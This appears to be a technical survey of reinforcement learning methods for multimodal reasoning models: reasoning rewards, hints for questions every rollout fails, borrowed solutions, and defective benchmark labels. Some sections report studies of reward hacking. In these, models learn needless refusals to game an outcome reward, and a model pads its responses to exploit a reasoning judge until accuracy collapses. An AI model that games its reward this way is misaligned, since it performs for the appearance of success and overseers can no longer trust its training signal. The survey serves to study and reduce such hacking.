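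Their method rewards correct intermediate conclusions at the steps that most change the model's chance of success. It also turns multiple-choice training questions into open ones, which makes guessing harder. But the three models also differ in their training data, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences produced the improvement. The figures are reductions in flawed reasoning, not rates, so we also can't tell how much was left.

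### A controlled study of reward hacking

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) varied the reward, the algorithm and the model size, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. In its main task, models had to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often wrong reasoning produces right answers, but a useful test of what models do with a faulty reward.

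The "outcome-only" reward in this study was based on whether the model refused, not on what its answer said. Refusing earned 3 points on a risky question and lost 1.5 on a harmless one. On an ambiguous question, refusing earned 2 points and answering earned 0.5. The "answer-aware" reward reduced the incentive to refuse and gave credit for words shared with a reference answer.

A much larger model judged whether each response was hacking, for example by refusing needlessly or ignoring the question. To find out whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the study introduced the newly rewarded failure rate:

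newly rewarded failure rate = P(the judge finds hacking | the response earns more training reward than the response of the model before reinforcement learning)

Suppose the judge finds hacking in 40 of 100 responses. Suppose also that reinforcement learning has raised the training reward on 50 of the questions, and 25 of those 50 responses involve hacking. The hacking rate is then 50% among the newly rewarded responses, compared with 40% overall, so the gains in reward go disproportionately to bad responses. The study found this pattern in models with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward.

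The measure's name slightly overstates what it measures. The earlier response may also have been a needless refusal, and because the reward subtracts 0.01 per word, a shorter refusal would count as a gain. A direct comparison strengthens the case. When the judge scored responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10, the smallest model's average fell by 0.98 under the outcome-only reward, while its training reward rose.

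The table gives the share of responses that the judge called hacking on clearly harmless or risky questions.

| Model size | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward | Answer-aware, plus keywords from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Ambiguous questions raised the 2B model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward to 48.1%. Larger models hacked less, but going from 8B to 32B barely helped under that reward. At 32B, the judge still preferred the earlier model's response on 54.9% of questions under the outcome-only reward, compared with 26.4% under the answer-aware reward.

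A separate stress test of the three algorithms gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted a point for almost everything else. GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53% across model sizes, while RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, had rates of 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. The study suggests that GRPO resists hacking better because its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. About half of GRPO's responses were still hacking, so changing the algorithm does not remove the need to fix the reward.

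### Five sound rollouts and three flawed ones

Suppose all eight rollouts answer the earlier triangle question correctly, so all eight advantages are zero. Five work from the labelled angles, and the other three guess from the triangle's shape.

Now a scorer evaluates the reasoning and gives each sound rollout 1 and each flawed one 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.484, so each sound rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 and each flawed one −1.29. Training then favours reading the angles, even though all the answers are correct.

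The result is the same if the flawed rollouts score 0.5 or even 0.99, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With only two different scores in a group, the advantages depend on how many rollouts get each score, not on how far apart the scores are. This helps when the scorer is right, but if it marks one of eight good solutions slightly lower for clumsy wording, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had made up the contents of the diagram.

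### Ranking the rollouts that pass

Jia and colleagues produce such scores by comparing the passing rollouts with one another. Their groupwise ranking reward works like this:

1. The model writes eight rollouts, and the checker marks the final answers.
2. A language model receives all the passing rollouts for the question at once and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. It may leave rollouts tied.
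3. Each passing rollout gets one point for every passing rollout ranked below it and half a point for every one tied with it. Dividing by the number of other passing rollouts puts the score between 0 and 1.
4. The method subtracts the average score, which is always 0.5, and adds the result to the checker's reward of 1. Wrong answers keep a reward of 0.
5. GRPO computes advantages from these totals in the usual way.

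If four rollouts pass and the judge ranks A first, B and C joint second, and D last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, so even the worst correct answer earns more than a wrong one. If fewer than two rollouts pass, or all the passing rollouts tie, the ranking changes nothing.

In the five-and-three group, each sound rollout beats three others and ties with four, which gives 5/7, or 0.71. Each flawed one ties with two and beats none, which gives 1/7, or 0.14. The total rewards are 1.21 and 0.64, and the advantages are again +0.77 and −1.29.

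Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with two other ways of scoring the reasoning. A process reward model marks each step as right or wrong and averages the marks. A generative judge reads one rollout at a time, writes a short assessment and gives the rollout a score between 0 and 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
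| Final answers only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With judge, one rollout at a time | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

The ranking raised reliability-conditioned accuracy from 47.4% to 54.7%. About two thirds of that gain came from fewer contradictions and a third from higher accuracy. The accuracy gain of 2.3 points is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on a judge. The process reward model prevented most of the contradictions but lost nearly all the accuracy gain. Jia and colleagues think the trained model's responses drifted too far from the ones the reward model had learned to score.

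The lead over the single-rollout judge is less clearly due to ranking itself. The ranking judge had the reference answer, which the other judge's instructions didn't include. The other judge also scored rollouts with wrong answers, so a well-written mistake could earn part of the reward.

Jia and colleagues also argue that ranking is more stable. When they repeated the scoring four times on the same rollouts, the variance was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 without. But ranking gives every wrong rollout a fixed score of zero, which automatically lowers the average variance. A fair test would compare only the passing rollouts. Ranking clearly does save computation, because one call to the judge covers the whole group.

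Neither judge saw the image, which is the bigger limitation. The single-rollout judge's instructions were not to penalise claims that could plausibly come from the image. Such judges can catch a response that derives −11 and answers 10, but they have little chance of catching one that invents a value on a chart.

### Checking what the model saw

Zhang and colleagues' method, PEARL, tests perception separately. Before training, GPT-4.1 turns each question and its answer into a checklist of simple questions about the image. For the triangle, one question might be what number labels the angle on the left. The model answers the checklist five times, without writing out any reasoning. If every answer is wrong, training skips the main question. Otherwise the model writes five ordinary rollouts, and the method multiplies their advantages by the average checklist score, capped at 0.5. GRPO also trains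 the model on the checklist answers, with a tenth of the weight.

All rollouts for a question share one checklist score, so PEARL can't distinguish the sound rollouts from the flawed ones in our example. Their advantages are all zero, and multiplying them by the score leaves them at zero. The model can still learn from the group if its checklist attempts differ from one another, and PEARL keeps such groups where DAPO would discard them. But those attempts only train the model to read the image, not to use what it shows.

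That lesson seems to help. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.1 before training, 44.2 with GRPO, 45.1 with DAPO and 47.9 with PEARL. Setting the weight on PEARL's checklist training to zero, with the rest of the method unchanged, reduced the score to 44.8. Most of the benefit therefore depends on practising perception, and the gate does little without it. Using a longer checklist based on detailed image descriptions also lowered the score, to 45.5.

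PEARL also improved a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, raising its average score from 62.0 to 63.5, whereas GRPO lowered it to 61.1. None of these scores measures how often a correct answer relies on invented evidence, so PEARL's effect on false positives remains an inference.

*ProSR* comes closer to testing individual rollouts. In its experiments on spatial reasoning, GRPO with rewards for correct answers and formatting raised accuracy on blank images from 37% to 54%. The share of questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the image rose from 39% to 58%. The test questions came from the same pool as the training data, so the model may have learned patterns in their wording or some of the answers.

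To discourage this, *ProSR* pairs each rollout with one generated for a blank image. If both give the same answer, it compares how the model's uncertainty rises and falls during the reasoning, and penalises patterns that are too similar. The penalty can differ between correct rollouts, so it can also restore a signal in an all-pass group. The penalty alone raised the average over five spatial benchmarks from 64.0 to 67.1 and cut the same-answer rate to 44%. The test is indirect, because a model could change its pattern of uncertainty without making better use of the image.

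### Normalising answers and reasoning separately

Most groups contain some wrong answers, and in those groups the difference between right and wrong answers can outweigh the difference between sound and flawed reasoning. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding two advantages. The first compares the final answers of all rollouts, as in ordinary GRPO. The second compares only the correct rollouts, using reasoning scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 from a judge, and is zero for wrong rollouts.

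The table compares this with a simpler method that multiplies the two rewards and normalises once. The mixed group has two sound rollouts with a reasoning score of 1, two with correct answers but flawed reasoning and a score of 0.5, and four with wrong answers.

| Method | Five sound, three flawed | Mixed group: sound | Mixed group: flawed | Mixed group: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 0 and 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
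| Rewards multiplied | +0.77 and −1.29 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Separate normalisation | +0.77 and −1.29 | +2.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

Multiplying the rewards still reinforces the flawed rollouts in the mixed group, though only weakly. Separate normalisation neither reinforces nor discourages them. The groupwise ranking gives the same numbers here as multiplication.

Tan and colleagues tested the method only on text. As Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics with answer-only rewards, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, but it stayed at around 44% with separate normalisation. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% with answer-only rewards before falling to 43.0%, and reached 51.3% with separate normalisation.

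Separate normalisation's lead over the multiplied reward, which reached only 46.7%, must come from mixed groups, where separate normalisation treats flawed reasoning more strictly and also produces larger updates. In an all-pass group, the two methods give exactly the same advantages by Tan and colleagues' own formulas, as the table shows. Tan and colleagues credit the extra signal in all-pass groups. Restoring that signal may still help, but this comparison doesn't show that it does.

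In another experiment, they replaced the judge's scores with random ones. The correct rollouts again had different advantages, but the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO, so a nonzero advantage is useful only if it reflects real differences in the reasoning.

| Remedy | Can it separate sound from flawed rollouts in an all-pass group? | Does it use the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | yes, from the steps | yes |
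| Judge, one rollout at a time | yes, from the text | no |
| Groupwise ranking | yes, from the text | no |
| PEARL | no, it scores the question | yes, through the checklist |
| *ProSR*'s blank-image penalty | partly, by comparing uncertainty | yes, by removing it |
| Separate normalisation | yes, if the judge can | tested only on text |

### Can a model hack the process reward too?

A reward for reasoning is also an imperfect measure, and a model can learn to exploit it in the same way. Tan and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on the judge's scores alone. Accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. The responses then grew much longer, because long answers scored well, and accuracy began to fall. After step 600, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's average score approached its maximum. By then the model was writing memorised filler unrelated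 to the question.

Adding visual evidence to the reward doesn't solve this by itself. In the controlled study of reward hacking, hacking increased at every model size when responses earned credit for naming things in the image (last column of the table). A response could earn this credit by listing objects without using them. On chart questions, the study instead used a vision-language model to check the evidence, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks because the task changed along with the checking method, and the same model supplied the training reward and served as the study's judge.

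Scoring the reasoning only when the answer is correct is a better protection. A long, confident response with a wrong answer then gets no reward for its style, which blocks the route to collapse that Tan and colleagues observed. But the protection is weakest in an all-pass group, where every answer is correct and the judge's scores alone determine the advantages. If the features the judge rewards lead to wrong answers, some rollouts fail and the checker lowers their reward. If those features are only padding or empty phrases about checking the result, the answers stay correct and the checker has no effect.

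Tan and colleagues also tried a deliberately bad process reward, which scored answers by length but only if they were correct. Accuracy reached 47.0% but then fell to 40.5% even with that restriction, ending below the final accuracy with answer-only rewards. When they applied the length score to wrong answers too, accuracy collapsed to 1.7%.

The quality of the judge therefore matters a great deal. On 332 correct responses, the judge in the main experiments gave the same score as the majority of three human annotators 94.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but high agreement is easy to reach if most correct responses deserve full marks. Using a larger judge and a finer scoring scale raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 51.3% to 54.7%. Both judges compared each response with a reference solution. For a question about an image, a judge would also need to see the image and interpret it more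 reliably than the model it is scoring.

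## What if a question is too hard for every rollout?

When the question is sound and the reference answer is correct, an all-fail group means the model didn't find a solution in the attempts it made. More attempts can turn up a rare solution. If the model would almost never find one, a hint or a stronger model's solution can get it started. In experiments with images, these methods scored about four points higher than plain GRPO on geometry and one to three points higher on broader tests. The main risk is that the model learns to finish solutions but still can't start them without help.

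### Rare success and no success

If a question has a pass rate of 1%, a group of eight rollouts has a 7.7% chance of including at least one correct answer, so the trainer needs about 13 groups, or 104 rollouts, for each group with a signal. A group of 64 raises the chance to about 47%. If the pass rate is zero, sampling more rollouts doesn't help.

Repeated failures don't show whether success is rare or impossible. A model's pass rate is seldom exactly zero, because the model gives almost every possible response some tiny probability. But a pass rate of one in a million is effectively zero in any practical training run.

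*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked this in text-only training on 64,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question at a time. For many hard questions, the model produced no correct rollouts for long stretches of training. This happened on more questions with a weaker model.

### Misreading the image or reasoning badly

One problem in *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO* places points A, B and C on a circle with centre O. Angle B is 40°, angle C is 20°, and the task is to find angle BOC. Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B doubled the 40 and answered 80°, but the correct answer is 120°. OA, OB and OC are equal, so angle BAC is 40° + 20° = 60°, and the angle at the centre is twice that.

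This is a failure of reasoning, because the question gives both angles in words. If the angles appeared only in the diagram, the model could also fail by misreading a label, and it would need a different kind of help. If a hint started the solution by stating that angle OAC is 20°, the model would not have to read that label, and it might reach 120° without learning anything about reading diagrams.

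Models often fail because they misread the image. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) traced 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista to misreading. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) counted 1,758 perception failures and 724 reasoning failures. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts came from visual perception and only 5% from abstract reasoning, but that benchmark tests intuitive judgements about images, so it should produce few abstract reasoning errors. All three papers count errors on benchmarks, and questions that a model fails every time during training could have a different mix.

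*Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4 to sort failures by whether they began with a misread image or with a faulty step after a correct reading. *What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tests the model directly, with separate questions about what the image shows and a text-only version of the same problem. A model that fails only the image questions has a perception problem, and one that fails only the text version has a reasoning problem. Some models pass both tests and still fail the original problem, and these failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors after reinforcement learning. Hints about only the image or only the reasoning may not fix them.

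When a model misreads an image, a hint can point it to the evidence without giving the answer. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside training. Shown three people in a vehicle marked "Scarborough Fire Dept", Claude 4.5 Haiku called them firefighters. After a hint about what to look at, it chose the correct option, "visitors".

Paying more attention to an image doesn't help if the model can't make out the detail. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to attend more to the image, and reports that this can backfire. When the image encoder turns a blurry 6 into an 8, more attention makes the model more confident in the 8. A sharper image would then help more than any hint.

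### Revealing the start of a solution

Hint-GRPO gives the model the first part of a correct solution and lets it write the rest. It needs training data with written solutions, which GPT-4o splits into steps beforehand. The researchers also removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so that the model couldn't pass by picking one at random. Training then works like this:

1. For each question, the model writes *M* groups of rollouts, where *M* is 3 in the main experiments. Group *i* starts from a share (*i* − 1)/*M* of the solution, so the first group gets no hint, the second gets a third of the steps and the third gets two thirds.
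2. The checker marks the final answers in every group.
3. The trainer takes the first group, in order of increasing help, that contains a correct answer. It computes advantages within that group and discards the others.

In the circle problem, the solution might have three steps: the two small angles at A are 20° and 40°, so angle BAC is 60°, so angle BOC is 120°. If every unhinted rollout answers 80° but some succeed when given the first step, the trainer uses the hinted rollouts. Once an unhinted rollout succeeds, the trainer goes back to using unhinted ones. The rule requires only at least one correct answer, so the trainer can still use a hint that makes every rollout succeed, which leaves all the advantages at zero.

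The hint goes at the start of the model's answer. When it was in the question instead, the model sometimes didn't use it, and the training questions no longer looked like the test questions. On three geometry tests, Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 43.2 without hints, 42.8 with hints in the question and 47.5 with hints in the answer.

Under plain GRPO, only 40% to 50% of this model's questions gave a signal. Less than 10% of groups were all-pass, so most of the lost groups were all-fail, which hints can help with. Hint-GRPO raised the share of questions that gave a signal. The table gives simple averages over seven geometry tests (the paper's printed averages are about two points higher, with nearly the same gaps).

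| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Hint-GRPO | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| Hint-GRPO with image correction | 36.3 | 40.0 |

Hints added 3.6 and 3.9 points to GRPO. Some of this gain could come from the extra attempts, since Hint-GRPO generates three groups per question and GRPO only one, and the paper has no comparison with three unhinted groups. A separate test suggests that the hints themselves help, because always giving a quarter of the solution, which needs no extra groups, beat plain GRPO. Giving half or three quarters lowered accuracy. The extra generation adds fairly little time, as training with two groups took 20.5% longer than with one.

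On the same three tests, removing the answer options raised the GRPO score by 3.9 points, and adding hints then raised it by another 4.3.

The image correction in the last row deals with a side effect of GRPO. As training went on, the model got better at answering test questions with the image removed, so it was relying more on the text. At test time, the correction runs the model with and without the image and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of token scores:

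corrected score = score with image + 0.8 × (score with image − score without image)

This added about one point. It changes how the trained model answers but doesn't make the hinted training depend more on the image.

### Using hints to find solutions worth imitating

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses a hint to obtain a correct response, then trains the model to give that response without the hint. The first pass through the data has no hints. After each pass, the method lengthens a question's hint by one segment if no rollout was correct and shortens it by one if any was. For a question with a hint, the model first writes ordinary rollouts, then writes revised responses using the hint and the checker's feedback. A revised response counts only if it earns a higher reward than every ordinary rollout.

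GRPO still trains on the ordinary rollouts, and their advantages are zero if they all fail. The new signal comes from a supervised update, which raises the probability of the accepted response given only the original question.

If an ordinary rollout succeeds with probability *p* and a hinted one with probability *s*, then *K* ordinary and *K*ₕ hinted attempts find at least one correct response with probability

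1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* × (1 − *s*)^*K*ₕ

If a hint raises a question's pass rate from 1% to 30%, four attempts with the hint and four without it have a 77% chance of producing at least one correct response, compared with 7.7% for eight ordinary rollouts. Phan and colleagues also prove that, if strong hints succeed at some fixed minimum rate, the time to learn a question grows with log(1/*p*) instead of at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Lowering the initial pass rate from 1% to 0.01% would then roughly double the time rather than multiply it by a hundred.

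In a simulation, each hard problem required four decisions that the starting model made at random, and the reference solutions were wrong on three of the eight kinds of hard decision. GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems and 0% on hard ones. RGPO reached 99.5% on the hard ones, although it accepted only 7.4 hinted responses per run on average. These were enough because the same decisions recur across problems. Without the reward test for accepting responses, the model copied the errors in the reference solutions, and accuracy stalled at about 13%.

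The experiments with images used Qwen2-VL models and multimodal mathematics:

| Qwen2-VL-7B | MMStar mathematics | MathVista mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuned on written solutions | 67.6 | 64.1 |
| RGPO | 70.1 | 73.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions produces much of the gain over the untrained model, so hints can't account for most of it. Comparing RGPO's training curves with GRPO's is a better way to judge the hints. On the 2-billion-parameter version, RGPO matched GRPO's final accuracy in about a third of the steps and ended higher. It also ended higher on the 7-billion-parameter version, where GRPO had less trouble learning.

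Phan and colleagues also tried always giving the full solution for every question. The training reward rose quickly, but the model was answering in a few tokens, straight from the hint, and it did poorly on validation questions without hints. A high training reward, or a high share of groups with a signal, doesn't show that hinted training is working, so the model needs regular tests without hints.

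RGPO reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Under its rule, when training makes three passes through the data, a question the model fails twice gets its entire solution in the third pass. The acceptance test checks only the reward, so a response that copies the answer from the solution can pass. The supervised update then teaches the model to produce that response.

### Searching longer on the questions that fail

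*EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses extra rollouts instead of hints. The model generates five rollouts per question and, if all five fail, generates 20 more at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely and the responses more varied. If the higher temperature doesn't change the pass rate, a question with a 5% pass rate has a 23% chance of at least one success in five rollouts and a 72% chance in all 25. At a 1% pass rate, the chance rises from 5% to only 22%. Generating 20 rollouts for every question also raised accuracy, but made each training step take about four times as long.

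From the second round, EFRame trains only on the correct rollouts and discards the rest, more than 95% of the total. It also stores rollouts with large advantages and replays them every five steps. Without this replay, the score fell below plain GRPO's. Wang and colleagues argue that a rare solution starts with such a low probability that clipping limits how much a single update can raise it, and that training on it only briefly mainly makes the model's output more random.

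On Geometry3K, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.4 before training, 50.8 with GRPO and 55.2 with EFRame, which took 35% more time per step. On four other benchmarks, the average rose only from 54.2 to 55.1. Like other replay methods, EFRame replays lucky guesses along with real solutions.

### Borrowing a stronger model's solution

If a larger model can solve the question, the trainer can add its solution to the group. *Beyond Where to Look* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with images, using Qwen2.5-VL-32B to help the 3B and 7B versions. For geometry, each group had seven rollouts from the model in training and one from the larger model. If only the larger model's rollout is correct, the group has a signal, even if the smaller model's pass rate is zero.

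The table shows averages for the 7B model over five benchmarks, after training on about 2,100 geometry questions.

| Training | With GRPO | With DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowed solutions | 57.2 | 56.9 |
| Borrowed, without token weighting | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Borrowed, with weighting, including wrong solutions | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| Borrowed, with weighting, correct solutions only | 58.5 | 59.5 |

Simply adding solutions to the groups did almost nothing. One reason is that GRPO is designed for rollouts written by the model being trained. To correct for this, Lu and colleagues multiply each token's weight by the smaller model's probability for that token divided by the larger model's. If the larger model gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the smaller one gave it 0.08, the factor is 0.1. The correction therefore gives very little weight to the tokens that the smaller model has most to learn from.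 The extra weighting counteracts this by favouring tokens that the smaller model underestimates, but it can at most double a token's weight relative to a typical one.

The full method gained 1.3 points with GRPO and 2.6 with DAPO. These are the best results from seven settings of the weighting strength, judged on the same benchmarks. The other settings also beat the baselines, often by less than a point. Every group included a borrowed solution, however easy the question, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from groups where every rollout failed.

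### Finding a signal among wrong answers

Two text-only studies look for useful differences among rollouts that all failed. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Before training, they average the activations at a middle layer separately for correct and wrong rollouts, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction that points towards correctness. During training, they score each wrong rollout by how far its activations lie along that direction, standardise the scores within the group, and add a tenth of each standardised score to that rollout's advantage.

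When every rollout in a group fails, the scores replace the missing advantages. Because the scores sum to zero, the update always makes some wrong answers more likely. This is useful if those answers come from nearly correct reasoning, but harmful if they only share the style of correct answers.

Accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.7 points across three models and two mathematics datasets. On code, it rose for one model, fell for another and stayed the same for the third. A random direction did worse than the measured one on both models tested, so the measured direction seems to carry some information. But over three repeated runs of the smallest model, the average rose only from 77.6 to 78.1, which is within the noise. RL-ZVP, the entropy-based method for unanimous groups, did slightly better at 78.6.

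Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how varied a model's wrong answers were. They asked Qwen3-8B each competition problem 32 times and divided the number of distinct wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers. Problems with more varied errors were more likely to improve after training, even among those the model had failed all 32 times. In the most varied quarter, about 80% improved.

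One of their examples suggests why. A problem asks for the sum of all possible radii of a circle, which is 9 + 41 = 50. The most common wrong answers were 9, 41 and 0. Some rollouts kept only one radius, and others cancelled a radius against its negative. The model had found both radii, but its rollouts made different mistakes. If every rollout had answered 9, the model would have had fewer ways to reach the solution.

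Liu and colleagues' training method penalises common wrong answers more than rare ones. It scales this adjustment by the average size of the wrong rollouts' existing advantages. When every rollout fails, those advantages are zero, so the method has no effect. Its gain of 6.3 points over DAPO on Qwen3-8B therefore comes from groups with both right and wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues recommend resampling when every rollout fails. For all-fail groups, error diversity is more useful for choosing which questions to retry. Questions where the rollouts all give the same wrong answer are also worth checking, because the reference answer may be wrong.

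Partial credit is easier to defend when the task has a natural measure of closeness. *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO* suggests scoring a box drawn around an object by how much it overlaps the correct box. A box that is slightly off is better than one that is far off. But in the circle problem, an answer of 119° isn't evidence of better reasoning than an answer of 80°.

| Method | Source of the signal | Can it help at a pass rate of zero? | Evidence |
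|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-GRPO | rollouts that continue a partial solution | yes, if the hint makes success possible | images |
| RGPO | correct responses written with a hint | yes, if the hint makes success possible | images and text |
| EFRame | extra rollouts at a higher temperature | only if the temperature makes success possible | images |
| Borrowed solutions | a stronger model's correct response | yes, if that model succeeds | images |
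| Activation ranking | differences among failed rollouts | yes, but it reinforces some wrong answers | text only |
| Error diversity | variety of wrong answers | no, except to choose what to retry | text only |

### Does the help carry over to the original question?

When a rollout starts from a hint, the model answers an easier question than the original. Hint-GRPO treats the hint as given and trains the model on what follows. In the circle problem, the model practises adding 20° and 40° but gets no direct practice in noticing that the radii are equal. DIVA-GRPO's reasoning hints and ContextRL's mistake reports also change what the model is responding to.

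RGPO and *Beacon* (2026) avoid this by training on the original question. Beacon is a multimodal method whose hints list subgoals and useful tools but never the final answer. It keeps the hinted rollouts and removes the hint from the input before the update. The model then practises the whole solution, but some steps may make sense only with the hint. For example, if a hint gives the value of an angle, the update teaches the model to state that value without reading it from the diagram. This could encourage the model to invent visual evidence, which outcome rewards already fail to penalise.

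*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text-only study, trains a second model to write the hints. That model gets a higher reward when a hint produces a mixed group and the resulting solutions would still be plausible without the hint. This seems a better target than the share of groups with a signal, because a hint that gives away most of the solution can also raise that share.

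Mixing hinted and unhinted rollouts in one group causes a separate problem. Suppose four hinted rollouts pass and four unhinted ones fail. The hinted rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so the advantages reflect which rollouts had a hint rather than which reasoned better. *ADHint* (2025) reports that in such groups the model learns to imitate the hints instead of exploring with their help. It also reports that a run that reduced hints on a fixed schedule, instead of adjusting them to each question's difficulty, produced increasingly random outputs late in training and collapsed.

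Some direct evidence suggests that this help can carry over to problems given without it. *POPE* (2026) trained text-only models with short openings from correct solutions, then tested them on the original problems without the openings. They solved 10% more of a hard training set within 16 attempts than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. The openings were poor material to imitate, but they helped the models reach points from which they could find their own solutions.

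### The case for postponing hard questions

The simplest alternative is to set the question aside and train on easier ones. This requires no written solutions or stronger model, and it frees rollouts for questions that already give a signal. If the model's pass rate on the hard question rises from 0.1% to 10% in the meantime, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight rollouts rises from 0.8% to 57%.

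Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, provide the best evidence for waiting. They trained text models on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Methods that added intermediate rewards, encouraged varied responses or assigned credit more precisely all failed. When they added easier versions of the task to the training set, without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the hard version too.

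Easier questions help only if the model can learn from them what the hard ones require. In the simulation by Phan and colleagues, the easy problems contained none of the hard decisions, and a model with near-perfect accuracy on them still had 0% accuracy on the hard problems. *POPE* also found that mixing easy and hard problems worked less well than its hints and tended to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. In the graph task, the easier samples were smaller cases of the same problem, but such cases are harder to find for a photograph or an unusual diagram.

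For misread images, the easier questions can be about the image itself, as in PEARL's checklist.

For questions with images, the closest thing to a test of postponing is EFRame's comparison with DAPO, which discards groups where every rollout fails and returns to the same questions on the next pass. DAPO scored 49.1 on Geometry3K, six points below EFRame and slightly below GRPO. But this version of DAPO also penalised long responses, and it took only 57% of GRPO's time per step, which is odd because DAPO normally generates extra rollouts. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether postponing a hard question is worse than searching for a correct answer right away.

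Given these results, it makes sense to retry failed questions occasionally with a few rollouts and give hints only on those the model keeps failing while it improves on related questions. Holding off on hints is also safer when nobody has checked the reference answer, because hints do harm if that answer is wrong.

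## What if the question, its recorded answer or the checker is defective?

If a question is defective, every rollout can fail however well the model reasons, so extra attempts and hints don't help. A wrong reference answer does more harm if the model sometimes produces it, because training then rewards the mistake. Broken multiple-choice questions are hard to spot because lucky guesses give them an ordinary-looking mix of passes and failures. Defects are common enough to matter. One audit of three image benchmarks found label errors in 10% to 20% of the questions it sampled.

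### Four kinds of defect

Eight well-reasoned rollouts for the earlier triangle question can all score zero if the diagram is missing or unreadable, the question doesn't say which of several angles it means, the dataset records the answer as 50 instead of 40, or the checker rejects "40 degrees". More training may teach the model to write "40" instead of "40 degrees", but it can't restore a missing diagram or correct the dataset.

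*MMPCBench* (2026) collects 3,146 deliberately flawed questions to test whether models notice the flaw. The largest category has 1,405 questions that leave out something needed for the answer, and 300 questions lack an image. These counts reflect the benchmark's design, not how common each flaw is in ordinary datasets.

### Right answers in the wrong form

*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a jet and correctly answers "Air France". The benchmark marks the model wrong because the recorded answer is "Airfrance".

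Six vision-language models answered six sets of short-answer questions, and a language model then re-marked about 37,000 answers that the official scoring had rejected. People reviewed 570 of these decisions and found that 97.6% of the answers the language model had accepted were acceptable.

| Benchmark | Share of official errors that were acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28–48% |
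| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 21–32% |
| DocVQA (documents) | 19–46% |
| ChartQA, machine-written questions | 0–4% |

The type of answer explains much of the difference. The official scoring was most often wrong about lists and text copied from the image, and least often about numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. These figures describe benchmark scoring, but training runs often use similar string matching. Questions about signs and documents therefore probably produce more false all-fail groups than questions about charts.

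A model can learn a consistent format if some rollouts already follow it, but it can't learn a general rule from a misspelt reference answer. If all eight rollouts write "Air France", they get the same reward, so there is no training signal.

*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* replaces the right-or-wrong reward with three levels: +1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 if the checker can't find an answer. Suppose four rollouts give wrong answers in the right format and four ignore the format. A right-or-wrong reward gives all eight a zero, so every advantage is zero. The three-level reward gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model at least learns the format.

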